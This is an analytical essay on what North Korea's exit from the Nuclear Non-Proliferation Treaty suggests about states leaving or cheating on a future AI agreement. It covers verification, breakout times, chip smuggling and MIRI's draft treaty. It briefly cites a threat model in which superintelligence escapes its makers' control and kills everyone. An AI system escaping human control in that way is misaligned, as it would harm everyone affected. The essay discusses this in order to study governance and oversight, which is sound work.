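# What North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty teaches about leaving an international AI agreement

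## What did North Korea leave, and what AI agreement could a state leave?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal under the treaty's exit clause. It did so in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. People who draft international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from the NPT, so North Korea's case is an obvious place to look for what might happen if a state left an AI agreement.

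No agreement limiting frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) is in force as of December 2026. The evidence for this comparison is therefore uneven, with nuclear history on one side and only draft treaties, scenarios and technical studies of verification on the AI side.

### The NPT's bargain and its exit clause

The NPT, in force since 1970, sorts its parties into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise not to transfer them to anyone else and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire a nuclear weapon. In exchange, Article IV recognises the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

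The bargain is awkward because peaceful and military nuclear work share much of their equipment. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. Article III therefore obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state declares what material it holds and keeps the books. Inspectors compare the books with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion early enough for other governments to respond, but they cannot physically prevent it.

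Article X, the exit clause, lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers have put its supreme interests at risk. The party must notify all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months in advance, and state in its notice which events it has in mind. It remains bound by the treaty during this notice period. The phrase "if it decides" leaves the judgement to the departing state, and Article X gives the Security Council no power to refuse the withdrawal.

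North Korea's path through the treaty ran as follows:

- **12 December 1985:** North Korea joins the NPT.
- **10 April 1992:** Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA enters into force.
- **12 March 1993:** It gives notice of withdrawal, then suspends the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.
- **21 October 1994:** It signs the Agreed Framework with the United States, a deal to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.
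- **December 2002:** It expels the IAEA's inspectors.
- **10 January 2003:** It announces its withdrawal from the NPT.
- **9 October 2006:** It carries out its first nuclear test.

North Korea's legal status remains disputed, since governments and lawyers disagree on whether the 2003 withdrawal ever took valid effect.

### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers create an AI model today through a training run, a long computation in which chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and after training they form a file that anyone with access can copy. The chips' processing capacity is called compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a trillion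 trillion operations.

A treaty that limits AI development needs something inspectors can count. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, which are ideas, or data and model weights, which are files. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. The supply chain is also very narrow. A *Summary* of the proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the US research group whose staff wrote it, explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors with access to a few factories could in principle record each new chip as it is made. Chips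 already in circulation are harder to track, and to find them Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence work, whistleblowers and the monitoring of power consumption.

Chips can be counted, as plutonium can, but it is harder to say how much compute is too much. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, and the physics behind that figure does not change. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows the equivalent figure for compute, the scale of training that produces dangerous abilities. They also point out that models trained with a given amount of compute become more capable as algorithms and data improve, so the figure keeps falling. An agreement that capped only compute would therefore become less strict over time. For that reason, they would also restrict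 some AI research, which inspectors would have much more trouble observing.

### Breakout in the two technologies

Arms control analysts use "breakout" to mean an open rush to build what an agreement prohibits. Covert breakout is the same work done in secret by a state that is still a party to the agreement. Breakout time is the time from starting the prohibited work to having the prohibited weapon or AI system. (Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme often count only the time until a state has enough fissile material for one bomb, which is shorter.) The response window is the time other states have to act before a breakout succeeds. It depends on both how fast the work goes and when they find out. If a breakout takes a year and nobody notices for eleven months, the response window is one month.

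For nuclear weapons, breakout time depends mostly on the material a state already has. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives rough times for converting different materials into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state has already built the necessary facilities and the non-nuclear components. Plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. A state that has to build the facilities first needs years.

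An AI breakout would have different stages. The departing state would have to assemble enough chips, or take over chips that inspectors had been monitoring, then train a model, and then do the further training that turns a raw model into a useful system. A covert breakout might involve a hidden data centre, or forbidden work disguised as permitted work in a declared one. If a state already holds the weights of a powerful model when it leaves, much of the work is already done, because it can copy the weights to any suitable chips. This route has no nuclear counterpart, since bomb material cannot be copied.

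### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to talk about AI, though not about limiting it. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that they had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Within two days, as President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The official texts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for all AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text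 uses "AI" throughout and says "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

It is uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a coming dialogue in Shenzhen in which the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and discussed AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump,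 calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

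Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still listed the next round for November. The leaders talked about AI, but it is unclear whether the officials held their meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

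Chips are already under national control. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. These restrictions show that governments believe they can track and withhold chips. But the United States imposed them on China, so China has made no commitment that it could withdraw from.

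Two wider initiatives date from the same month. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

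The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law has an exit clause. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it that month. It requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. Under Article 35, a party may leave at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The departure takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. The convention obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems. It also does not cap what AI systems can do, so a government would not need to leave it to train the most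 powerful model in the world.

### Two proposals for an agreement with limits

The MIRI draft is a model treaty against superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI published it in November 2025 and has since revised it. Its fifteen articles would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries would sit on an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consensus, and a technical body under the council would carry out inspections. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. States would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. In 2025, a cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

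A group that stayed under the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so sixteen of them running at half their peak rate would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the prohibited one. The training limit is strict by present standards. MIRI notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as much compute as the limit allows.

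The draft also permits sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action against anyone building superintelligence. A party can withdraw on 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues believe the draft would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they expect any real agreement to arrive in stages. In an early stage of MIRI's outline, Washington and Beijing set up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and notify each other before major training runs. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles those secure channels, but nothing announced so far resembles the advance notice of training runs.

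Plan A is a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group widely known for its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. It describes a slowdown and then a pause in AI development that the United States and China agree on and verify. Readers can check what each clause of the draft treaty would permit a departing state to do, while Plan A puts events in order, which makes its assumptions about timing easier to examine.

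### Three proposed lessons, and the matter of speed

North Korea's exit suggests three lessons to anyone designing such an agreement:

1. Exit follows cheating. North Korea had broken its obligations well before it announced that it was leaving.
2. Monitoring ends before the dangerous work. The inspectors were already out of the country when the announcement came.
3. Great-power vetoes block a response. The Security Council imposed no penalty until after the 2006 test.

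All three generalise from a single, unusual case. North Korea was a small, poor and isolated state leaving a treaty with nearly 190 other parties, whereas the state leaving an AI agreement might be one of the two powers that founded it.

The other large difference is speed. Three years and nine months passed between North Korea's announcement and its first test, which gave other governments time to negotiate, threaten and disagree. An AI breakout might take far less time. A notice period could then matter less, because the departing state would need little time once it was free to act, or it could matter more, because the remaining parties could count on no other time. The same uncertainty applies to post-exit obligations, the duties and physical restrictions meant to hold after a state has left. They would have to work almost immediately, against a government that had just declared itself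 no longer bound.

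## Does a state leave only after it has cheated?

North Korea cheated before it left the treaty, and few people outside its government dispute this. It is less clear what other governments knew at each step. That matters because the parties to an AI agreement would have to act on what they knew at the time.

### A declaration that did not add up

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report, the inventory against which inspectors would check everything that followed. It declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. North Korea said it had produced the plutonium in 1990 in a single campaign of reprocessing, chemically separating it from the spent fuel of a small reactor at Yongbyon.

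Inspectors arrived that month and took samples at the reprocessing plant. By July they had found that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

The method dates reprocessing by how much americium has since built up in the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium. A year later the americium amounts to about 5% of the remaining plutonium-241, and after three years to about 16%. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) describes how inspectors applied this method to residues from glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle radioactive material. The residues came from three reprocessing campaigns between 1989 and 1991,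 but North Korea had declared only one.

Inspectors could not tell from the campaigns' dates how much plutonium the campaigns had yielded. IAEA officials estimated 7 to 14 kilograms, according to Peh and Park, enough for about one to two bombs. In its formal report, however, the agency said only that it could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". To narrow that range, inspectors needed to examine the liquid waste, because its amount reflects how much fuel went through the plant.

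US satellites had photographed what looked like camouflaged waste sites. In September 1992 inspectors briefly visited one of them, a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey. They later received information that it had a level below ground they had not seen. North Korea refused to let them return to take samples, and refused access to a second site across the road from a known waste store. It objected that both were military sites and that the agency was relying on a third party's intelligence.

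On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection, which can reach places and records that ordinary inspections do not cover. The agency's Board of Governors backed the request on 25 February and told Blix to report back within a month. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March, before the Board formally found it in non-compliance on 1 April. The Board based that finding on North Korea's refusal of access. It concluded that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, which is weaker than concluding that it had diverted some.

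North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, Pak (1995), circulated the country's rebuttal in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. According to the letter, the plutonium mismatch arose because the agency had averaged across fuel rods instead of calculating the damaged ones separately, and the waste mismatch arose because scientists had poured plutonium solution into the waste tank after an experiment in 1975. Neither explanation is absurd, but North Korea would not allow sampling at the two sites, which would have helped to test both. Peh and Park add that the glove-box residues, the waste and the spent fuel all contradicted the declared inventory, which makes a single arithmetical error a poor explanation.

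### The second programme

The Agreed Framework of 1994 froze the plutonium programme and left the question of the missing kilograms for later. It also limited inspectors to monitoring the frozen facilities at Yongbyon and one unfinished reactor elsewhere. They had no authority to search other places until construction of the two promised power reactors was well advanced. Peh and Park blame this restriction for the IAEA's failure to find North Korea's uranium enrichment programme.

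In October 2002 US officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a uranium enrichment programme. They said their hosts had admitted it, but North Korea denied making any such admission. No outsider had seen an enrichment plant. In 2005 Foreign Policy In Focus, a US think tank, judged that by most public accounts the uranium programme was much further from producing usable material than the plutonium programme. In 2010 North Korea confirmed that the uranium programme existed by showing visiting American scientists a plant full of centrifuges. It is still uncertain how far the work had got in 2002.

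The accusation ended the Agreed Framework. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in November, and by mid-January North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

The secret programme started the crisis, but it did not supply the first bomb. The 2006 test used plutonium, and most of the plutonium North Korea had by then came from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that IAEA inspectors had been watching since 1994. North Korea held those rods openly, under an agreement it had signed, and reprocessed them after the inspectors had gone.

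### Was leaving the last step of cheating?

There is a simple argument that a state leaves only after it has cheated. A state that wants a forbidden weapon gains from staying in the treaty while its program is secret, because membership brings technical help and reduces suspicion. Once inspectors find evidence of cheating, membership mostly brings more inspections, which the state can end by leaving. North Korea's safeguards agreement, for example, bound it only while it was a party to the NPT.

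Leaving may also reduce a state's legal exposure. The NPT has no provision on responsibility for breaches committed before a withdrawal, and Foreign Policy In Focus warned that unless some international body objected, North Korea's exit would make its earlier violations moot in practice. In 1993, North Korea threatened to leave when the IAEA pressed for inspections, and an essay from the Hoover Institution infers that it was "a good bet" the country had things to hide.

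The 1993 dates fit this argument well. Notice of withdrawal came 15 days after the Board demanded access and before the month was up.

Peh and Park think critics draw the wrong lesson from this case, because the NPT and the IAEA have no power to punish anyone and should be judged on whether they expose violations in time for governments and the Security Council to act. By that standard the system worked. Inspectors caught a false declaration within about two months, and their findings gave the United States grounds to negotiate the freeze.

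This argument is persuasive about the plutonium, but the campaigns that inspectors detected in 1992 had taken place before any inspector had access, because North Korea took more than six years to conclude a safeguards agreement that the treaty expected within 18 months of the start of negotiations. The inspectors also missed the enrichment programme altogether. Peh and Park explain that failure well, but governments had agreed to the restriction that caused it.

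Good detection can also hasten an exit. Peh and Park acknowledge that strict institutions may provoke withdrawals. North Korea is an obvious example, since it gave notice 15 days after the Board's demand.

The rival explanation is that North Korea left because of American pressure and a bargain that was falling apart. North Korea has always said so. Its 1993 statement, issued after the United States and South Korea resumed a large military exercise, said its position would not change until the United States stopped its "nuclear threats". Its 2003 justification again blamed US hostility.

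These statements are self-serving, but they fit much of the record. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because Moscow had made membership a condition for supplying four power reactors. Peh and Park interpret the 1993 notice as a deliberate crisis, meant to bring Washington into direct talks. It succeeded, and North Korea suspended the notice once the talks produced results. A government that trades its membership for benefits can be expected to leave when the benefits stop, as the fuel oil deliveries did in November 2002.

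Neither reading explains all the facts. American pressure in 1993 or 2002 cannot explain why North Korea separated plutonium between 1989 and 1991, or why it covered this up with a false declaration. But if violation led directly to exit, North Korea should have left much sooner. It stayed in the treaty from 1994 to 2002 with the discrepancy unresolved and, for at least part of that time, a second programme under way. The most plausible account is that the violations created the dispute and the state of the bargain determined when North Korea left. If that is right, other governments could infer from evidence of cheating that exit was possible, but could infer almost nothing about its timing.

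### What one exit can show

Some 190 states have stayed in the NPT, and several of them cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors failed to find before 1991. Libya gave up its own secret programme in 2003. The IAEA has found Syria and Iran in breach of their safeguards obligations. None of the four has left. North Korea, the only state to leave, had also cheated, but because most known violators stayed, a violation alone was not a good reason to expect a state to withdraw.

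The reverse inference, that a state which leaves has already cheated, rests on a single case, North Korea. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Because the only state to leave had cheated, the rule gives a two in three chance that the next state to leave will have cheated too. That is not much better than even odds, and the rule assumes that the next case will resemble the first. There is also a counterexample from another treaty, because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without first breaking it.

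North Korea may also be a poor guide to how other states would behave. Foreign Policy In Focus pointed out that the country had never fully complied with the treaty since joining. The 190 or so states that stayed also provide little evidence about compliant states that want to leave, because most either never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's. North Korea's case shows that a state can exploit a treaty and then abandon it, but not that states are unlikely to leave in other ways.

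### What cheating on an AI agreement would leave behind

Under the MIRI draft, a state could cheat by keeping undeclared chips, training a model above the permitted size, or doing forbidden research. These violations leave very different traces.

| Violation | What outsiders might notice at the time | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secret plutonium separation | A reprocessing plant, waste tanks | Isotopes that date each campaign |
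| Undeclared chips | Gaps between sales records and physical counts, power use | The chips themselves, wherever they are |
| Prohibited training | Power use, network traffic, staff who talk | Weights and logs, which a state can hide or delete |
| Prohibited research | Recruitment, researchers who go quiet, whistleblowers | Notes, code and what people remember |

Inspectors compare records with actual stocks to check for missing plutonium, and the same method has already turned up an apparent shortfall of chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on. Some suspect the rest went to China in breach of US export controls, though nobody has proved it.

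Across all such cases, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the processing capacity of one H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of world compute. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

The estimate of smuggled chips matters because an AI agreement would begin, as safeguards in North Korea did, with a state declaring what it already had. The smuggled chips correspond to the plutonium that North Korea separated before the inspectors came. If the first declaration is wrong, every later check starts from a wrong number. The estimate does not predict how China would behave under an agreement, because China has never promised to refuse these chips and selling them is legal there.

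A chip does not carry a record of its past work the way plutonium does. In 1992 inspectors could work out what a laboratory had done three years earlier from residue in a cabinet. A chip used last year for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to recommend videos, unless someone arranged beforehand for it to keep a tamper-proof log. Inspectors would therefore have to catch most prohibited training while it was happening, or learn of it from a person. If they lost access for six months, they might never reconstruct what they had missed.

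MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes another way to cheat under the first version of the draft. A state could collect thousands of chips in small groups, each under the 16-chip registration limit, and train one model across all of them over the internet. The rules forbade this, but inspectors who found one group would have had no proof of what it was for.

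MIRI now proposes to count memory as well as processing capacity. Its simulations indicate that this would nearly double a cheat's costs and require five times as many sites. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that an operation with tens of thousands of sites could stay secret, since technicians would have to visit each one and any of them might talk. That seems right for a company or a country with a free press. It is less clear that technicians in another closed state would talk, since North Korea's did not.

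Suspicion of cheating on an AI agreement would lead to a dispute much like the one over North Korea's waste sites. The MIRI draft relies on challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could demand to see a particular place. A government with something to hide could say the place was a military data centre, which would often be true. The IAEA told North Korea that a site's military status did not exempt it if inspectors had reason to look there, and offered to discuss ways of protecting unrelated secrets. An AI inspectorate would need the same rule in writing before any government refused an inspection.

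Forbidden research is the hardest violation to detect, and openness may make it easier to carry out. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public so that regulators everywhere could see what companies were doing. One of its co-authors estimates that about 38% of progress in AI capabilities would then leak in a form that a covert project could use, compared with 7% if governments kept algorithms under tight security.

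### How much could a covert project hide?

Plan A's median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could covertly divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 0.1% and 1.4%. The estimate assumes that the effort starts a year before the deal and that the United States never obtains unambiguous evidence of a violation. One co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20% over the first ten years.

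These figures are the judgements of people who designed the plan, and no one has measured anything comparable. They also depend on finding nearly all the chips that already exist. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the scenario's creators expect to trace 98.5% of them. They expect to find most of these because giant data centres are hard to hide, and the others through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. Sales records are least useful for smuggled chips, because the recorded buyer no longer has them. China could fill that gap by voluntarily declaring those chips.

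A hidden 0.5% of the world's compute would be small relative to the lawful projects but large in absolute terms. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 0.5% would be a million. At half their peak rate, and ignoring the time lost moving data between them, a million H100s would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in well under an hour. Whether a hidden stock of that size is tolerable depends on what the agreement is for. Plan A requires covert projects to stay behind the lawful ones, which they probably would with so much less compute. The MIRI draft requires that nobody build a dangerous model at all, and a hidden stock of a million chips would defeat it.

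The AI Futures Project also argues that a covert project would not be worth the risk. In the scenario it wrote, it gives such a project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. A reader on its blog replied that China could gain without winning, because the deal would slow the United States in the meantime. The reply has some merit, although the deal would slow China's lawful projects too. By the same logic, a state could take the simpler course of not cheating and still benefit from its rival's restraint.

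### Leaving without having cheated

A state could declare every chip, admit every inspector and obey every limit for years, and then give notice of withdrawal. It would keep its chips, its engineers and the weights of every model it had lawfully trained.

Something similar is possible under the NPT. Foreign Policy In Focus noted in 2005 that Japan had plutonium from its power programme and the expertise to build weapons if it chose to. North Korea also held its 8,000 fuel rods lawfully, in the sense that the Agreed Framework let it keep them under monitoring. But a state with a civilian nuclear programme still has to separate the plutonium, shape the metal and build a working device before it has a bomb. An AI programme needs far less conversion, since the chips that run a permitted model can train a forbidden one and the same people would do the work.

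The lawful stock of chips might also be larger at the end of an agreement than at the beginning. Plan A lets compute grow during the slowdown so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. It calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would speed up a race if the deal collapsed. The MIRI draft sets a low ceiling on training, so a departing state would have weaker models, though it could still have its chips.

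A state that cheats before leaving would look quite different to the remaining parties from one that complies until it leaves. They may detect the cheating years before the exit. North Korea's first discrepancy appeared ten and a half years before its final exit. The warning was vague, since nobody could say whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms, but it gave other governments a documented breach to act on.

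A state that complies until it withdraws does not give the warning that cheating would. Inspectors would report no violations up to the day it gave notice. Other governments might see it stockpiling permitted chips or moving data centres away from its borders, but both have innocent explanations. They could use their accurate inventory to estimate how quickly the departing state might act, but they would have no violation to punish, because the agreement gave it the right to leave.

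Plan A's creators seem to worry more about collapse than about cheating. One of them puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%, against the 20% for a covert project. Breakdown covers more than lawful withdrawal, so these figures don't directly compare withdrawal with cheating. Still, an agreement designed around North Korea's example would focus mostly on cheating, which these forecasters think is the smaller risk.

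A state whose secret superintelligence programme is going well has good reason to stay in an AI agreement, since leaving would attract attention. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after its secret nuclear work had come to light. The most dangerous violator of an AI agreement might therefore finish its project without ever withdrawing.

### When a party stops fearing what it gave up

North Korea wanted the bomb for protection against the United States, which its government considered a threat, and nothing in the NPT gave it a reason to fear its own weapons. In most arms control, likewise, each state would like to have the weapon but gives it up so that others will too, or because it gets something else in return.

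The MIRI draft assumes a different motive. It predicts that superintelligence built with present methods would escape its makers' control and kill everyone, including the people of the state that won the race. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, starts from a similar premise, that the race ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A government that believes the race ends in extinction would have little reason to cheat or leave, because it would be harming itself by breaking out.

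A simple calculation shows how much the agreement depends on this belief. Suppose a government values sole possession of a controllable superintelligence at V, counts losing control of one as a loss of L, and puts the probability of that loss at p. If it expects others to keep the pause, building is better than pausing when (1 − p)V is greater than pL, or when p is below V/(V + L). A government that thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should therefore build once it puts the risk below 10%. At 50%, it would gladly keep the agreement. If its scientists persuaded it that the true figure was 5%, it would want to leave, even if no chips had been moved.

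The other half of the AI 2040 premise, the fear of concentrated power, helps less. It restrains governments that expect someone else to hold the power, but a government that expects to hold it may find the prospect attractive.

Progress in research into controlling advanced AI could also undermine the agreement. Both proposals aim to allow time for this research, but if it went well, the estimate of p would fall and governments would start to want the system they had feared. They would probably not change their minds at the same time. One government might trust a new safety method that the other considered worthless, and the second would then face a rival about to build a system that the second believed could kill everyone. A party might even leave first because it suspected that the other was becoming less afraid.

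No inspection could detect such a change directly, and an election or a change of leader could cause it overnight. Plan A's open research would help somewhat, because every party could test the same safety results and argue about them before anyone left. If each state kept its safety research secret, the first sign that one had changed its mind might be its notice of withdrawal.

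## What can outsiders still see once inspectors are gone?

By the time North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, the IAEA could no longer account for the country's plutonium. North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 21 December 2002, the last inspectors left on 31 December, and the announcement came on 10 January 2003. From then on, other governments had to work out from a distance whether North Korea was making a bomb.

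### Watching a plant that was switched off

The IAEA had kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously since 1994. The Agreed Framework's freeze was easy to check because it covered all work at five facilities: the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel fabrication plant and two unfinished reactors. A broken seal or steam from the cooling tower would have pointed to a breach at once. Fifteen cameras ran day and night. According to an IAEA account of the mission, inspectors worked in pairs for about two weeks at a time. They usually told their hosts the evening before which buildings they would visit, but they could carry out surprise inspections within an hour.

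The most important material under seal was the roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods that North Korea had unloaded in May 1994 and stored in a pool of water beside the reactor. Inspectors had wanted to check whether these rods were the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed, because an earlier load could have been a source of undeclared plutonium. North Korea removed the rods too hastily for them to do so, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). American specialists then helped pack the rods into 400 steel canisters, a job that took until June 2000.

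### December 2002, day by day

On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise remove them itself. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, replied the same day that North Korea would breach the safeguards agreement if it did so, and proposed a meeting of technical experts.

North Korea answered on 14 December that the freeze came from its deal with the United States, so the IAEA had no say in ending it. ElBaradei accepted that the freeze was over. But the safeguards agreement still applied, and his staff needed time to decide which seals it required and which had served only the freeze. North Korea did not wait. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002), a report to the agency's Board, gives this sequence:

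- **21 December:** North Korea cuts most of the seals at the reactor and disables the cameras there. The IAEA sends a list of the equipment that must stay.
- **22 December:** It cuts every seal and disables every camera at the spent fuel pool.
- **23 December:** It cuts seals at the fuel fabrication plant.
- **23 and 24 December:** It removes seals and disables cameras at the reprocessing plant, and tells inspectors that the reactor will restart within one to two months.
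- **27 December:** It tells the IAEA to withdraw its inspectors, and says it will prepare the reprocessing plant for operation.
- **31 December:** The last two inspectors are due to leave.

About a hundred North Korean officials and staff watched the dismantling. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the tapes from all fifteen cameras, so the agency had a record until the cameras stopped recording, but none after that.

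The Board met on 6 January and called on North Korea to cooperate urgently. North Korea announced its withdrawal four days later, 19 days after the IAEA lost sight of the fuel rods.

### What became of the fuel rods

North Korea later said it had reprocessed all the rods in one campaign from mid-January to the end of June 2003. The best outside check came from Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who visited Yongbyon with an unofficial American delegation on 8 January 2004. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) told the US Senate that many canisters in the pool were open or missing. When he asked about the closed ones, his hosts let him choose one at random and open it under water. It was empty, and he concluded that the rods were gone.

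His hosts also showed him a jar that they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal. He did not see the equipment for making the metal and could not sample the waste, so he could not tell whether the reprocessing plant had run in the first half of 2003. North Korea's figures are at least consistent with one another. At the claimed rate of 375 kilograms of uranium a day, processing 50 tonnes of fuel would take about 133 days, which fits within that half-year.

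The usual estimate is that the rods could yield 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs. Hecker took the figure from David Albright, a physicist who has long studied the North Korean programme. No outside inspector weighed what North Korea actually recovered.

Governments had much less evidence while the work was under way. *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2003) identified a steam plume at the reactor but no obvious activity at the reprocessing plant. North Korea later said the plant had been running for about two months by then. Either the work did not show in the photographs or North Korea's account is wrong.

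In April, North Korean officials claimed to have finished reprocessing, but few people believed them, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress. The disbelief was justified, since the officials who met Hecker said reprocessing ended in June. North Korea had reason to exaggerate, because a government that fears attack may want its enemies to think it already has the bomb.

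Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to contain. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated that the gas is difficult to detect more than about 200 kilometres from the plant. Even a clear reading would not show how many rods North Korea had processed, as an analysis for the BBC's *North Korea's Intelligence* (2003) pointed out. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the New York Times reported in July 2003 that sensors on North Korea's borders had picked up raised levels of the gas, and that some analysts traced them to a second, hidden plant. No such plant has come to light.

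### What a roof can hide

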